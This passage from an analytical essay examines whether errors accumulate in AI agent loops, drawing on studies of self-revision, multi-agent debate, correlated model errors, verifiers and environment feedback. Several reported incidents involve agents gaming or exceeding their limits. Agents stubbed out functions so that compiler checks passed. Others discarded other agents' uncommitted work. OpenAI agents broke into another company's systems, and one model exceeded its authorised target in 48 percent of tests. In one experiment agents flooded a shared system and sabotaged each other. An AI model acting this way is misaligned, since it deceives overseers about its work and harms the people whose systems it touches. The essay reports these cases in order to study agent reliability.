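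The rates also depend on the prompt. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and the model broke 28 of them. It broke 100 when the prompt also included material from another model. So *a* and *b* are specific to a model, task and prompt, and an agent loop changes its own prompt in every round.

### What would turn a ceiling into a decline

The strongest version of the argument needs quality to keep falling, which constant rates alone can't explain. The obvious candidate is rates that get worse. Suppose that in the invented case, again starting from 0.50, the repair rate falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three rounds while the regression rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3. Accuracy rises to 0.60, then falls to 0.56 and 0.44, because the worsening rates lower the ceiling it moves toward from 0.75 to 0.25.

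Contextual drag is the tendency of wrong drafts in the prompt to produce similar new errors. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3-32B solved 78 percent of the Game of 24 puzzles from scratch, 43 percent with one wrong draft in the prompt and 25 percent with two. A loop that keeps all its failed attempts in the prompt might therefore get steadily worse at repair. But on some of the competition maths sets, a second wrong draft did not lower accuracy further.

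GPT-OSS-20B declined gradually when it repeatedly revised its own answers, seeing only its previous answer each time. This decline does not by itself show that the rates worsened, because constant rates would also produce a gradual decline if the model started above its ceiling. With constant rates, the decline would eventually level off.

Quality can also fall because the task grows. If *n* in LeCun's formula now counts the steps of a plan, and each step has a 5 percent chance of error, a 10-step plan is entirely right 60 percent of the time and a 50-step plan only 8 percent. Agents that add steps in every round can therefore become less likely to produce a plan that works from start to finish, even if the quality of each step stays constant. This only matters for tasks that need every step to be right. Two agents cutting a server bill, for example, can get a fifth of their steps wrong and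 still save money.

Finally, some errors can't be repaired. Deleting a false sentence from the plan does not restore a database the agent deleted two rounds earlier. For such damage the repair rate is zero, so LeCun's formula applies, and the chance that everything is still intact falls as the loop runs longer. This supports the claim that errors accumulate, but it offers little reassurance, because these errors are themselves harmful.

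### Ever right and right now

A loop that ends with a wrong answer may have produced the right one earlier. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, measured how often this happens when a model repairs programs. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, 30 faulty Python functions and made it revise each one three times, even if it had already succeeded. They repeated this five times under each of six kinds of feedback, for 900 runs in all. A program counted as correct only if it also passed tests that the model never saw.

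In one condition, covering 150 of the runs, the model received an up-to-date report before each revision with the number of visible tests its program passed and details of up to three failures. The loop was therefore not closed, and the model had better information than the argument assumes.

| After revision | Right now | Right at some point so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 84.7% |
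| 3 | 69.3% | 85.3% |

By the end, 16 percent of the runs had produced a correct program and then lost it in a later revision. Revisions still produced a few new correct programs, but they broke more than they produced.

The drop depended on the kind of feedback. When the model received only a pass-or-fail result for its program, accuracy was 70 percent after the first and second revisions and 72 percent after the third. With no feedback, it was 68.7 percent after the first and second revisions and 70.7 percent after the third. Gao and colleagues conclude that more rounds don't consistently help or hurt.

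Constant rates also predict poorly in the detailed-report condition. The percentages imply that the second revision repaired 4 of 27 wrong programs and broke 26 of 123 right ones. At those rates, about 58 percent would be right after the third revision, but the actual figure was 69 percent. Perhaps the programs that were easiest to break had already broken. In a separate experiment, the same model with the same kind of report broke only 5 of 135 correct programs. In all five cases, the model replied that the work was done and included no code, which the software counted as a broken program. Some of what looks like bad judgement in such loops may therefore come from how the software handles replies.

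In the two-rate model, the gap between the two columns of the table keeps widening while the rates hold. If *q* is the share of answers right at the start, the chance that an answer has never been right after *t* revisions is (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)^*t*, which shrinks towards zero. In the invented case, where *q* is 0.50, about 99 percent of answers have been right at some point within ten revisions, but only 75 percent are right at the tenth.

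Saving the best version would close this gap. If the loop never replaces a right answer with a wrong one, the regression rate is zero and the ceiling becomes 100 percent, provided that every error has some chance of repair. Yang and colleagues tested this by using the correct answers to stop work on each question once the model got it right, and accuracy climbed towards 100 percent. But the same stopping rule inflated the early results on self-correction. A loop can easily store old versions, but it needs a way to tell which one is right.

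A verifier raises the ceiling only if it approves right revisions more often than wrong ones. Suppose it approves right revisions with probability *g* and wrong ones with probability *f*, and the loop keeps the old version whenever the verifier rejects the new one. The repair rate becomes *ag*, the regression rate becomes *bf*, and the ceiling becomes *ag*/(*ag* + *bf*). In the invented case, a verifier that approves 90 percent of right revisions and 10 percent of wrong ones raises the ceiling from 0.75 to 0.96. One that approves both equally often leaves the ceiling at 0.75 and makes the loop take longer to reach it.

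Gao and colleagues replayed their 900 runs to see which programs different stopping rules would have accepted. When the loop stopped as soon as the model declared its program finished, 29.5 percent of the accepted programs were wrong. Also requiring the program to pass the visible tests cut this to 2.4 percent. The share of runs that ended with an accepted, correct program rose from 70.3 to 77.8 percent.

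They then tried a live version, in which the software kept the last good program and replaced it only if a new one passed additional tests. All 135 runs that began with a correct program still had one at the end, compared with 122 without the safeguard. But the safeguard also rejected some useful changes, and repairs of wrong programs fell from 100 to 93 out of 135. The experiment was too small to rule out chance as the cause of either difference.

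The two server agents have no such tests for their plan. Their files may well contain an earlier version of the plan, from before one of them wrote that the database was unused, and a single command would restore it. But an agent that believes the false claim will probably think the newer plan is better because it saves more money.

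## Does a second agent count as outside feedback?

The server agent wrongly recorded the database as unused, and its partner might question that claim. The partner's criticism is not outside feedback, because the partner is also inside the loop, but it can still help if the partner makes different mistakes or has seen something the first agent has not.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that agents with the same evidence cannot create new information about the right answer by talking to each other, because their messages depend only on that evidence and on chance. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses the same principle to argue that one agent with the full context can in theory do at least as well as a team that passes messages about it.

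Both results assume a model that extracts all the information in its evidence, which real models rarely do. Tran and Kiela expect teams of agents to match a single agent when the context is too long or noisy for one model to use well. But one model can reread the evidence, so a second agent is worth adding only if it helps more than a second attempt by the first.

### When both agents must approve

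Suppose the server agents adopt a rule that neither carries out a step unless both approve it. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the shares of wrong steps that each agent approves. Gao and colleagues give the probability that a wrong step passes both as

*f*₁*f*₂ + *D*

Here *D* is the rate at which both agents approve the same wrong step, minus the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. If each agent approves 20 percent of wrong steps and their mistakes are independent, 4 percent get past both. If *D* is 0.10, 14 percent do. In this example *D* can be at most 0.16, which happens when both agents approve the same wrong steps and the second agent catches nothing the first missed.

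Gao and colleagues measured *D* using the programs from their repair experiment, which Qwen2.5-7B had written. The judges were a fresh copy of that model, the larger Qwen2.5-14B, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B from another company. Each judge approved the 70 percent of programs it rated highest. On wrong programs, the two Qwen models' approvals had a correlation of 0.64, and *D* was 0.06. The correlation between Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek was only 0.02, but DeepSeek was a much worse judge. About 24 percent of the programs it approved were wrong, compared with 4 to 5 percent for the Qwen models.

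These figures imply that each Qwen model approved roughly 10 percent of the wrong programs, and DeepSeek more than half. If the two Qwen models' errors had been independent, about 1 percent of the wrong programs would have passed both models, but about 7 percent did. Qwen2.5-14B alone approved about 9 percent, and 5 or 6 percent passed both it and DeepSeek. Adding a second model to Qwen2.5-14B didn't help much, because the smaller Qwen model made similar mistakes and DeepSeek made so many.

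The estimates are rough because they come from only 30 programming tasks. The plausible range for the Qwen correlation runs from 0.10 to 0.94. The result also depended on how lenient the judges were. When each judge approved 75 percent of the programs, the two judges' mistakes overlapped more than chance would explain in all three pairs, including the pairs from different companies.

### How much models' mistakes overlap

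Larger studies also find that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

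Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in much newer models. They asked three models from competing companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) which of two answers to a prompt was better. On 400 pairs from a standard test, the models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

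Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is their average error correlation. The three strong models count as about 1.4 judges, and ten weaker judges with a correlation of 0.21 count as about 3.5. This number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, not how accurate the majority will be.

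Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent evidence, because the average error correlation between a strong and a weak model was only 0.07. Adding five small open-weight models to six strong ones raised the equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of the three strong models alone was more accurate, at 93.3 percent compared with 91.5 percent for the mixed group. As with DeepSeek, independence helped little when it came from less reliable judges.

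Some of the shared errors may come from faults in the tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) is a small study in which GPT-4.1 and Claude models often shared confident wrong answers. It lists flawed questions, similar training and common misconceptions as possible causes. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the correlation between strong models barely changed on this test. They did not establish what caused the correlation.

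A group's errors can also overlap more than comparisons between pairs suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 5.2 percent of the problems, whereas the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3 percent. The result rests on only 17 problems, so the exact gap is uncertain. A vote among the models cannot produce the right answer to a problem that all of them get wrong.

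Even when one model has the right answer, a group may not choose it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

Copies of one model can be even more alike. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples from experiments at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In an early version of a test where agents built a game together, 18 of 30 named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, more than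 half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. The two server agents have neither advantage if they run on the same model and read the same plan.

### When agents have seen different things

Suppose instead that the second server agent has read a log showing that the accounting software uses the database at the end of every month. It has information the first agent lacks, so the proof about shared evidence no longer applies. That information can save the database only if the second agent mentions the log and the first agent believes it.

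Psychologists study this problem in people with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice, while facts known only to individual members favour the right one. Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four copies of the same model, which discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. In 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups of the other Claude models chose correctly only 17 to 36 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. In most of these groups, discussion failed to overcome the misleading shared facts.

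Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recorded where such a discussion failed when five copies of the small model Llama-3.1-8B chose among four options. One copy with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5 percent of the time, but the debating group did so only 18.2 percent of the time. All the agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6 percent of cases.

Agreement also seems to have kept the agents from changing their answers. When an agent and its four peers all favoured the wrong option, the agent abandoned it only 4.4 percent of the time. When the researcher replaced the peers' messages with messages about other questions, that figure rose to 63 percent. The group even scored higher with the irrelevant messages, at 24.8 percent, about the same as guessing. The results for Mythos 5 suggest that a much stronger model behaves differently.

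A group can also fail because its members trust each other too readily. In another experiment, Anthropic had an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent wasn't warned about this, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Newer models were better at discounting the liar. When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent accuracy, while the Sonnet models, a less powerful line of Claude, fell to 62 percent.

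Anthropic points out that making all agents more trusting or more sceptical would reduce one of these failures and worsen the other. In a hidden-profile task, the group has to believe a lone dissenter with decisive evidence, whereas the agent with the scouts has to disbelieve a lone source that contradicts the others. If the second server agent objects to deleting the database, the first has to work out which situation it is in.

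### Debate compared with more attempts

In a *debate*, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then revise their own. This often beats a single attempt, but it uses more computation. A fairer baseline is the most common answer from independent attempts by the same model, using as much computation in total as the debate.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with independent voting, using 23 small open-weight models on four tests of maths and general knowledge. A single attempt averaged 80.4 percent, three agents debating for three rounds averaged 84.4 percent, and nine independent attempts with a vote averaged 84.8 percent. Debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total as voting, because the agents reread each other's answers. Teams of three different models also scored 1.04 points lower when they debated than when they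 answered independently and voted.

In this study, debating agents changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. Teams that mixed different models overturned 64 percent of the wrong majorities from the first round, compared with 43 percent for teams of identical models. But nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In a separate test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6 to 87.2 percent after one exchange and then stayed flat through the fifth round, much as it levels off in repeated self-revision.

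Debate with a second agent can even give worse results than self-review. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate between copies of one model with isolated self-correction. On hard multiple-choice questions, Qwen scored 66.7 percent with self-correction and 60.7 percent with debate. Ministral scored 65.3 and 62.0 percent, and Llama 47.7 and 45.0 percent. Debate used more than twice as many tokens in every case.

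Other comparisons mostly agree. Tran and Kiela gave single agents and five kinds of team the same budget of reasoning tokens for questions that require several linked facts. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best, except when the budget was too small for useful reasoning. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed eight studies that compared teams with repeated sampling or with a single agent on a matched budget, and found that the teams scored 4.2 points lower on average. Most of these studies were sceptical tests of claims about teams, so the average may not represent the whole field.

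*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. With up to about twenty times the computation of one ordinary attempt, the best vote among independent attempts scored 68.7 percent, the best debate scored 70.0 percent, and a system in which several models repeatedly combined each other's answers scored 71.4 percent. The gains over voting are small, but they show that exchanging answers isn't always a waste of computation.

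Teams may have a larger advantage on work they can divide. Anthropic set 45 agents to search 15 software projects for security flaws, with a shared forum and instructions to review each other's findings. The group running Mythos Preview, an earlier strong model, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, but Anthropic had told them to look only in the core code. Within that code, the two approaches found a similar number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the group mostly found flaws that the independent agents did not.

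Debate usually improves on a single attempt in these studies, so they give little support to the idea that agents ruin each other's work. They support the narrower claim that adding copies of a model to a closed loop achieves little that the same computation couldn't achieve without discussion. That helps the case for a brake on competence, at least for tasks that the agents can't usefully divide.

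### When agreement makes a bad plan look safe

Agreement between agents may be weaker evidence that an answer is correct after they discuss it than before. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debating copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered hard multiple-choice questions about as accurately as a vote using similar computation. But all five agents agreed on a wrong answer in 16.4 percent of cases after debating, compared with 2.4 percent for five independent attempts. A rule that lets the server agents delete anything they both agree to delete could therefore be less safe if they talk first.

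Agents' statements of agreement can also be misleading. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debate opinion questions. The models reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of replies when instructed to use a friendly tone, but in only 10 to 19 percent when instructed to use a hostile one. Yet at the end of a debate, they held their original choice in at least 92 percent of comparisons. These questions had no right answers, so the study can't show whether the models should have changed their minds. But it suggests that a note in the server plan reading "both agents agree" might reflect the wording of the prompt more than any real check.

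This matters most for growth in severity, because the second agent's approval can remove the last obstacle to a harmful step. Shared habits can also increase activity without increasing competence. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to share a system with limited capacity for jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they all flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted. Agents don't always behave alike, and copies that Anthropic gave conflicting goals sabotaged each other, but neither similar behavior nor conflict limited the agents' activity.

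Working in a group also seems to reduce competence less in the newest models. Mythos 5 lost about 15 points by working in a group on the hidden-profile tasks, while the other models lost more than 60. Part of the loss is easy to avoid, since even the weaker models were right nearly every time when one agent had all the facts. The company could give both server agents the log instead of relying on one to tell the other about it.

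## Does acting in a real environment supply the missing correction?

An agent with access to the server can run a command that lists every program that connected to the database in the past month, instead of waiting for someone to give it the log. The list will include the accounting software, which neither agent could have identified by rereading the plan. Most agents with tools can get this kind of external feedback, so their ability to correct mistakes depends largely on how well they use it.

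### How an action returns information

When the harness runs a command the model wrote, the result depends on facts that may not be in the prompt or the model's training data, such as which files exist or what another program is doing. The result adds some of those facts to the prompt.

Some results are much more informative than others. When a program crashes, the error message usually gives the line of code that failed. A server that rejects a request may return only a number meaning "not found" or "access denied". A person may take a day to answer, but can supply a fact that isn't on any machine, for instance that the finance department plans to use an old database for next month's audit.

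Feedback can raise the repair rate by showing the model that something is wrong, and sometimes where. In experiments by Tyen and colleagues, models were much better at fixing mistakes when given the location. Feedback can also lower the regression rate, because a passing test is a reason to leave a program alone, and a test that fails right after an edit shows which change to reverse. But the agent benefits only if it runs the right command, and an agent that has already concluded the database is unused has little reason to check its connections.

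### Current, outdated and missing feedback

Gao and colleagues measured these effects in a controlled experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They saved one wrong and one correct version of each of 27 short Python functions. The models revised each version once or returned it unchanged, with five runs for each kind of feedback, so every count in the table is out of 135.

| What the model received | Wrong programs repaired, 7B | Wrong programs repaired, 14B | Correct programs spoiled, 7B | Correct programs spoiled, 14B |
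|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current test report | 113 | 120 | 5 | 4 |
| Current pass-or-fail result only | 105 | 115 | 0 | 4 |
| No feedback | 97 | 126 | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text, as long as a report | 105 | 119 | 2 | 17 |
| Outdated test report | – | – | 12 | 34 |

The outdated report listed the tests that the faulty version had failed, but the prompt presented it as a report on the correct version. The larger model then broke 34 correct programs, compared with 4 when the report was current. One function encrypts text by shifting each letter four places along the alphabet, and its faulty version shifted letters by twelve. After reading the outdated report, the smaller model changed the shift from four back to twelve in all five runs.

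That 22-percentage-point difference was the only one of 12 planned comparisons to remain statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The longer prompt may also have caused part of the damage, since the larger model spoiled 17 programs when given neutral text of the same length.

The comparison between current feedback and none is less clear. The smaller model repaired more wrong programs with a full report than without one (113 compared with 97), but it also spoiled five correct ones by replying without any code. The larger model repaired slightly fewer programs with the report, but spoiled four instead of ten. In the two-rate model, the larger model's ceiling would be about 97 percent with current reports and 93 percent without feedback. It could already repair 93 percent of the wrong programs unaided, which left feedback little room to help. This may be because the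 functions came from a public test set that it could have seen in training.

The experiment suggests that a current report makes a model less likely to edit correct programs. The larger model edited 47 percent of the correct programs when the report showed that they passed, and 78 percent when it received neutral text.

Tests are much less useful to an agent that can't act on the results. Gao and colleagues also gave agents 24 real bugs from nine Python projects. The agents could search the code, edit it and run tests, with a limit of 15 actions per run. The researchers ran each of four models 288 times, and the largest model was more capable than either of the two in the first experiment. Only 27 of the 1,152 runs ended in an accepted repair, and some of those repairs were wrong. Three of the models each used up all their actions in at least 276 of their 288 runs. The agents had outside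 information but lacked either the skill to turn it into a repair or an interface they could use well enough to do so.

### Two large software projects

Stronger models can do far more with feedback, as Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes. Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript. He wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, and used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for the work. Rust's compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run, rejects many of the memory errors that had repeatedly caused problems in Bun. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is not independent.

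The port took 11 days and about 50 workflows. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote or repaired code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied their corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran in parallel with 16 agents each.

The reviewing agents caught some serious errors, including one that would have made the program free the same memory twice. But none of the first draft worked, even after they had reviewed every line. The agents then ran the compiler, which found about 16,000 errors. They divided these among themselves and fixed them, then moved on to Bun's existing tests. Those tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so the agents could use them to check that the Rust version behaved like the old one. Two days after the first full automated run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code only when every test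 passed on all platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

The individual workflows were agent loops, but Sumner repeatedly corrected the process that ran them. He spent about three hours planning with Claude and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, reading their output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Before merging, he checked that the tests were really running.

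The finished program seems to work well. According to Sumner, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used it since June, and Willison (2026) supports this claim, having found an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code. The Bun team estimates that the port cost about $165,000 at list prices and would have taken three engineers about a year. The team has found and fixed 19 regressions. One arose because Rust removes certain checks from release builds, and one of those checks also ran code that a feature needed. The feature still worked in debug builds, so the bug was easy to miss.

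In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a project with less supervision. Over two weeks, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler for just under $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor. Carlini left the agents to direct their own daily work and spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback that would let them do so.

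Compiling the kernel gave all 16 agents the same feedback, so they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established C compiler, compile a random selection of the kernel's files and leaving the rest to Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it broke, an agent could narrow the search by giving GCC more of the files. Different agents could then work on different, more specific failures.

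Progress still levelled off. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks on every change. He then tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations but largely failed, again because fixes broke working features. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's ability. An earlier model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any large real project. A better model had thus raised the limit on progress, though feedback had not removed it. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, creator of the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

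Neither project ran a comparison without tests, so we can't tell how much of the success came from feedback, though both authors thought the tests were essential. The projects do show that loops of error-prone agents can produce large working programs when the feedback is good, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors must derail any long run.

### How long a task agents can complete

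METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that agents can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A 12-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, not to how long the agent works.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data in early October 2026 indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for this 50 percent horizon. It still failed a fifth of the tasks that take a person about 70 minutes.

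LeCun's formula for compounding errors predicts a steeper decline. If every extra minute of task length carried the same risk of failure, an 80 percent horizon of 70 minutes would imply a 50 percent horizon of about 3.6 hours, not 12. The margins of error are wide enough that the formula could still be right, although Metavert's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also show a gentler decline than it predicts. Agents that notice and repair their mistakes would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of easy and hard tasks at every length, which makes it only weak evidence of recovery.

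METR urges caution about its exact numbers. In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated that its 80 percent horizons might need to rise by about 20 percent, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 50 percent increase. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements may come some time after a model's release, or not at all. The full title of METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

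Outside analysts agree that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the normal variation between people would change each horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

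Agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 35 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 percent in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such gaps arise because researchers need benchmark tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, which leaves out much of the mess of ordinary work. If Naam is right, METR's horizons are mostly evidence about agents in settings where good feedback is possible.

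### When the feedback is poor

Many environments provide less useful feedback than a compiler. The server agents might make fifty changes before a bill arrives, and the total would not show which changes saved money. A report can also be out of date by the time an agent reads it, as in the experiment with the encryption function. Two agents on the same server could cause this problem, because each one's changes make the other's last report less reliable.

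Bad work can also pass tests. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on real bugs, one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, ran with an automatic gate that accepted a repair only if it passed certain tests. Six of its nine accepted repairs were wrong. Carlini warns that the checks must be "nearly perfect", or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

An agent may pass a check without doing the work the check is meant to verify. When Sumner's agents had to get the Rust code to compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, which removed the error messages but also the functions' code. A person had to notice that the feedback was rewarding the wrong thing. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

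Some feedback arrives too late to fix the mistake. If the server agents delete a database that has no backup, the accounting software's error message at the end of the month will be accurate and specific, but the agents won't be able to recover the records.

### What works and what is permitted

Even prompt and accurate feedback usually shows only whether an action worked, not whether the agent was allowed to take it. A server may refuse a command because the agent lacks the rights to run it, but the refusal only reflects the access settings somebody chose. If a company gave its agents an administrator's password to save time, the server will accept commands that nobody at the company would have approved.

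About two minutes into the first full run of Sumner's project, agents began using version-control commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes, including other agents' work. Each command worked as intended. The agents needed a rule against such commands, so Sumner had Claude add one to the workflow's instructions.

In the server example, the feedback could encourage the harm. The agents delete the database, the server confirms the deletion, and the projected bill falls. As far as they can tell, the plan is working, so they look for more databases to delete. Better feedback about costs would make them better at cutting costs, and so quicker to find and remove other things the company needs.

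An agent that can't complete a task by permitted means may be especially likely to exceed its permissions, because every permitted attempt fails. OpenAI built a test of this after the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the public version, did so in 48 percent of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

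OpenAI presents the improvement as evidence that Astra better understands what users intend. If so, a model can learn something about what it is permitted to do that it can't learn from the environment. But this is the developer's own result on one kind of test, and it doesn't show that Astra would stay within its limits elsewhere. It also doesn't support the idea that failed self-correction acts as a brake, since the more capable model exceeded its limits less often.

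### Where feedback is scarce

A defender of the argument could accept all this for programming but reply that much important work has no equivalent of a compiler. It may take years to learn whether a business strategy works, and a new research direction may never be clearly confirmed or refuted. In such fields, an agent loop may receive so little useful feedback that it is nearly closed, even with internet access.

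EURISKO, a self-improving program from the early 1980s, offers some support. It could modify its own problem-solving rules, but Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed rules that led nowhere. The program had no reliable way of its own to identify which changes had helped.

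METR's November update also gives the defender some evidence. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But these results don't show that a loop gets worse as it runs. The models may be weaker at such tasks because developers find it hard to train them where a computer can't check the answer. More feedback during a run might not make up for that weakness, and better training might reduce the need for such feedback.

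The availability of feedback doesn't neatly predict success either. OpenAI's agents completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve its models, even though code is the usual example of work that can be checked.

AI can also speed up research without a fully autonomous loop. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on an 11-week METR investigation, which found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but human researchers remained in control and mainly used the models as assistants. The researchers supplied the judgement that the models lack, which fits the defender's view that models still need outside correction in open-ended research. However, METR also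 saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

Persuasion is a weaker example for the defender, because people's responses give the agent feedback. An agent that sends a thousand messages can learn within hours which wording gets replies or payments, and use it in the next thousand. That is enough for fraud, which only requires the payment, though the agent may learn little about whether it has changed anyone's mind for good.

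The defender's reply is most convincing for growth in competence at long-term strategy and open-ended research when no person judges the results. It is much less reassuring about growth in severity, because when feedback is slow, an agent can act on a bad strategy for months before any result shows that the strategy was bad.

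## Can trained verifiers raise the limit?

Where no compiler, bill or server reply will reveal a mistake, a developer can train a model, called a verifier, to look for it. The verifier is part of the loop, so its verdicts are not external feedback. But it may have learned from thousands of expert judgements before the run began, and it can apply what it learned to work that no expert has seen. A loop can therefore use outside information about what counts as a mistake even if it gets no external feedback while it runs. This helps only if the verifier is better at recognising wrong answers than the generator, the model that writes them, is at avoiding them.

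### Why judging can be easier than producing

As with the SAT logic problems, checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving it. A mathematician may need months to find a proof that a colleague can check in a day.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this difference into a measurable quantity, the *generation-verification gap*. A model writes many answers to each question, a verifier scores them, and the researchers discard the answers with low scores. In this simple form,

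gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

If 40 percent of the answers are right before filtering and 50 percent after, the gap is 10 points. A gap of zero means the scores don't help pick out right answers.

Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8 percent of a set of small sudokus, and filtering added 17 percentage points. Three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, so even an easy check needs a model that can apply the rules reliably. On trivia questions, filtering added less than one point at every model size. Song and colleagues had expected checking to add little there, because a model either learned the fact in training or didn't.

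The server plan's claim that the database is unused is more like a trivia answer than a sudoku solution, because a verifier can't confirm it by reasoning alone. A good verifier might still reject it because the plan gives no evidence.

When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap grew with the verifier's capacity and shrank with the generator's, since stronger generators make subtler mistakes. A verifier that works well today may therefore be too weak for a stronger generator.

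### What a verifier's approval is worth

*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent for mathematical research that uses a verifier in its loop. A generator writes a candidate solution, and the verifier checks it for flaws. If the verifier finds none, Aletheia outputs the solution. If it finds minor flaws, a reviser edits the solution and returns it to the verifier. If it finds a critical flaw, the generator starts again. Aletheia can also give up without an answer.

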